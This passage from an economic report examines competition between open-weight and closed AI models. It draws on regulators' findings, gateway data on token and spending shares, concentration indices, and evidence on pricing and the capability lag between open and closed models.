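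The result depends on the values chosen. At k = 0.25, the same requirement raises welfare from 145.4 to 154.2. With these values, the loss occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the model covers. The loss can disappear if the company can use its experience with a competitor's model, or if disclosure does little to make that model easier to adopt. A requirement that lets a competitor in can also raise welfare if entering the market is costly.

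A more basic limitation is that the theory assumes the developer controls the price of running its model. A developer could not raise that price fivefold if twenty hosts offered the same weights. The result therefore applies better to a licence like K3's than to Apache 2.0, and it is a weak argument against openness rules that would let anyone host the model.

### What public authorities concluded

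In its 2024 report, NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on competition among the most advanced developers, because compute and other resources would remain scarce. It thought markets for applications might become more competitive. But it also warned that open weights could create a false impression of competition, with many companies offering AI products while a few still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff.

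In an April 2024 update on foundation models, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It warned that firms that control critical inputs could restrict access to them, and that firms with strong positions in other markets could use those positions to limit customers' choice of AI.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was mainly about safety. It counted wider control over AI among the benefits of open release, but argued that there were other ways to pursue those benefits when a model was too dangerous to publish.

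Regulators have since looked at cloud computing and distribution. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, and described their terms on revenue sharing, control and exclusivity. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the EU's rules for digital "gatekeepers". The next month it opened a case about Meta's restrictions on rival AI providers' use of WhatsApp to reach people. A provider shut out of WhatsApp would lose that route to users whether its model was open or closed.

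## What prices, usage and spending show

In 2024 NTIA mostly had to predict how open weights would affect competition, because few outsiders knew which models companies used or what they paid. Gateways have since made some of this visible. On the two gateways with the best public data, open-weight models went from a minority of tokens in 2025 to a majority in 2026, but customers still spend most of their money on closed models.

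### Entry and prices in 2025

Demirer and colleagues collected each host's prices and each model's usage from OpenRouter's public pages, including old copies in the Internet Archive. They added ability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and checked many of their findings against data on companies that buy model access through Microsoft Azure. Three of the four authors list Microsoft or Amazon among their affiliations.

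During 2025 the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of hosts from 27 to 90. Most of the new developers specialised in open-weight models, while the number of closed developers stayed about the same. These counts probably overstate entry somewhat. A company that modifies someone else's weights can count as a developer, and some hosts may have existed already and joined because OpenRouter's traffic had grown, from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion according to a16z's *State of AI*. Still, a tripling of hosts in a year is good evidence that open weights let firms enter the hosting business.

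Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same ability score. Even so, their share of tokens stayed below 30% throughout the period Demirer and colleagues studied, and it declined after August 2025.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied the same platform from May to September 2025. Closed models processed 80% of tokens at six times the average price of open ones. Together, those two figures give closed models about 96% of the money:

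(0.8 × 6) / (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.96

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that both cost more and scored lower than an open-weight alternative. If customers had switched in all these cases, the average price would have fallen by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, Nagle and Yue estimated that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. That extrapolation is shaky because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. The estimate also assumes that benchmark scores measure what customers care about, but a company has good reason to pay more for a closed model if its own tests show that the model makes fewer mistakes on its invoices. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

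Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in familiar brands or wariness of foreign models could explain why customers stayed, but they could not separate these causes. Changing models on OpenRouter takes little programming, so most of the switching cost there must come from testing. Companies also seem to rely mostly on one model. In the Azure data, more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their usage.

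### More tokens, little money

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway that handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. It has published monthly figures since May 2026. The table's April and June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

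| 2026 | Open-weight token share | Open-weight spending share | Anthropic's spending share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | about 61% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

Heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% by Vercel's October edition. Vercel revises its older figures, and Kitson gives 13% for April, but a revision of that size doesn't change the trend.

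DeepSeek accounts for most of the rise through July. Its share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to about a quarter in July, when its cheapest model, V4 Flash, cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. Over the same months Google's share fell from nearly 40% to 11%, though part of that drop was the end of a surge in April. Google's share fell most in consumer products such as personal assistants, where DeepSeek's share grew. This is the clearest case in the data of an open-weight developer taking usage from a large closed one.

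DeepSeek's gains brought it very little money. When the open-weight share of spending jumped in July, more than 90% of the increase came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Their new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. So open-weight developers started to win a noticeable share of spending when some of them began charging much more.

Vercel's July figures are detailed enough to estimate the HHI by developer. Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. The squares of these shares sum to about 1,790. The remaining developers together had 22%, and none was bigger than Google, so they can add at most about 230. The token HHI was therefore between about 1,790 and 2,020, close to the American agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

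Anthropic's 65.1% share of spending alone contributed about 4,240 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The next three developers had 24% between them, so the total was between 4,400 and 4,900, depending on how they divided it. Measured by spending, the market was about as concentrated as one with two equal firms, compared with five when measured by tokens.

The two indices also moved in opposite directions in July, when token use became less concentrated and spending became more concentrated. In June, the four largest developers' token shares gave an HHI of at least 2,200, while the spending HHI was between about 4,100 and 4,400. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37% in July, and spending on Anthropic's models grew by about 45%, calculated from Vercel's shares. Open-weight models were gaining share in a fast-growing market without reducing Anthropic's revenue from it.

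A high HHI would matter less if the leader kept changing, and individual models do lose their lead quickly. In July, 81% of tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models that had not been there six months earlier. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models there had a half-life of six weeks. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest token share at some point in 2025. But Anthropic received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway every month from December 2025 to August 2026, so customers were often replacing one Anthropic model with another.

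The investor Tomasz Tunguz describes similar turnover among open-weight models on OpenRouter, where DeepSeek lost its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi before newer releases changed the order again. By his figures, open-weight models accounted for 69% of the tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model by June 2026. Vercel's figure for the same month was 29%.

The price American businesses paid per million tokens fell about 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to data from the spending-management company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of that work may have gone to cheaper closed models, so the decline doesn't measure the switch to open weights. The heaviest 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, also cut their spending per employee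 by nearly 10% in August, an early sign that the most valuable customers can economise too.

People who think the market is concentrated often say that three firms hold 88% of US companies' API use. The figure comes from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and a major investor in Anthropic. Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, which would put the HHI at at least 2,770. Menlo gains if people see Anthropic as the leader, though Vercel's spending data give Anthropic an even larger share. Nagle and Yue also used Menlo's estimate of the market's size to scale up their result to $24.8 billion.

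### Why the sources disagree

In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Stefan Thomas, a law professor at Tübingen, examined revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as possible measures of market share. He concluded that companies use models in so many ways that it is hard to find comparable data that cover the whole market.

Gateways cover only a small part of AI usage. Vercel's handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, while a16z put OpenAI's API alone at about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025, or roughly 270 trillion that month. The API figure excludes use of ChatGPT and other subscription products.

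Gateway customers are also unusual. A company that wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, so gateways attract companies that like to compare and switch. Vercel's first *AI Gateway production index* reported that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average, whereas most companies in the Azure data used one. A few heavy users can also skew the totals. In June open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. Vercel benefits when companies use many models, because they then need a gateway.

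Other measurement choices make open-weight use look smaller than it is. Vercel's token and spending shares count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only when these developers run their own models. If a customer uses OpenAI's gpt-oss through an independent host, Vercel does not count it as open-weight use. The data company Databricks includes gpt-oss, Llama and others in its index, but it compares only the open and closed models that it hosts. When a company runs a model on its own machines, nobody outside the company can see how many tokens it processes. The company pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens, so this use doesn't appear as spending on models either.

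Vercel also values every token at the developer's published price, although large customers often negotiate discounts. This could overstate spending on closed models, but probably not enough to change the result. In August, customers would have needed a discount of about 84% on closed models for spending on open and closed models to be equal.

Thomas argues that where data are this incomplete, authorities should stop treating market shares as a separate first step and study the effects of competition directly. He also says researchers should collect more evidence, especially through surveys. For open weights, the most important effect to study is whether closed developers charge less because customers have an alternative.

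### Do open models hold down closed prices?

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. Investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips. But R1 was known for being cheap to train as well as for its open weights, and an equally cheap closed model might have caused the same alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so the fall is weak evidence of whether investors expected them to charge less.

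Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a better test because Vercel recorded how customers responded. By the last full day of July, K3 ranked eighth by tokens on Vercel's gateway. The average price per token fell 13.6% that month, but it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Customers saved money by moving work to cheaper models, and closed developers as a group do not seem to have cut their list prices in response to K3. One month may be too short for those developers to react, and Vercel's data would not show private discounts.

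Anthropic's premium grew at the same time, with its tokens costing 3.4 times the average of all other developers' in June and 4.4 times in July. Vercel's figures imply that Anthropic's average price barely changed while the average for everyone else fell by about a quarter, so the larger premium doesn't show Anthropic using market power to raise prices. Most of that fall came from customers buying more of the cheapest tokens, such as those from DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. Anthropic offered no tokens at such low prices but still increased its share of spending.

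Kitson reported that nine in ten teams using Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 model cut back in August. The largest number moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which was roughly half the price per token. The threat of losing customers to open-weight models or to OpenAI may have encouraged Anthropic to offer a cheaper option. In early September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days Astra accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models. Customers were still willing to pay more for the best models when open alternatives were widely available.

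A small lead in ability can protect the prices of closed models. In September 2026 Mozilla cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were on average about four months behind closed ones. Mozilla's own estimate was 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, a 4.4-month lag means the leading closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the leading open-weight model can. Nagle and Yue had found a lag of three to six months in 2025, so open-weight models have roughly kept pace with closed ones.

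If a six-week half-life means that a model's traffic halves every six weeks, only about an eighth of it remains after four months. By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one four months later, most customers have moved to something newer, and the closed developer has earned much of what it will make from the older model.

Open-weight models near the frontier also offer smaller savings than the cheapest open-weight models. Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper. A company that needs a very capable model would save little by switching, and the cost of testing and extra errors could easily cancel the savings. The savings are much larger for simple, high-volume work, where DeepSeek has grown fastest.

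Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching a leading 2023 model had fallen about a thousandfold, but it is harder to say how much of the fall in prices since 2023 is due to open weights. Better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed developers account for some of it. OpenAI might have offered something like GPT-5-Nano to keep up with Google's cheap models even if DeepSeek had never published any weights.

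Comparing hosts of the same open-weight model avoids part of this problem. Demirer and colleagues used daily price differences between such hosts to estimate that a 10% price cut would increase a host's token usage by only slightly more than 10%. They could not rule out that other factors affected both prices and usage. But if the estimate is right, many customers don't move to a cheaper host straight away. Competition between hosts may therefore take longer to push prices down to cost than the ease of switching would suggest.
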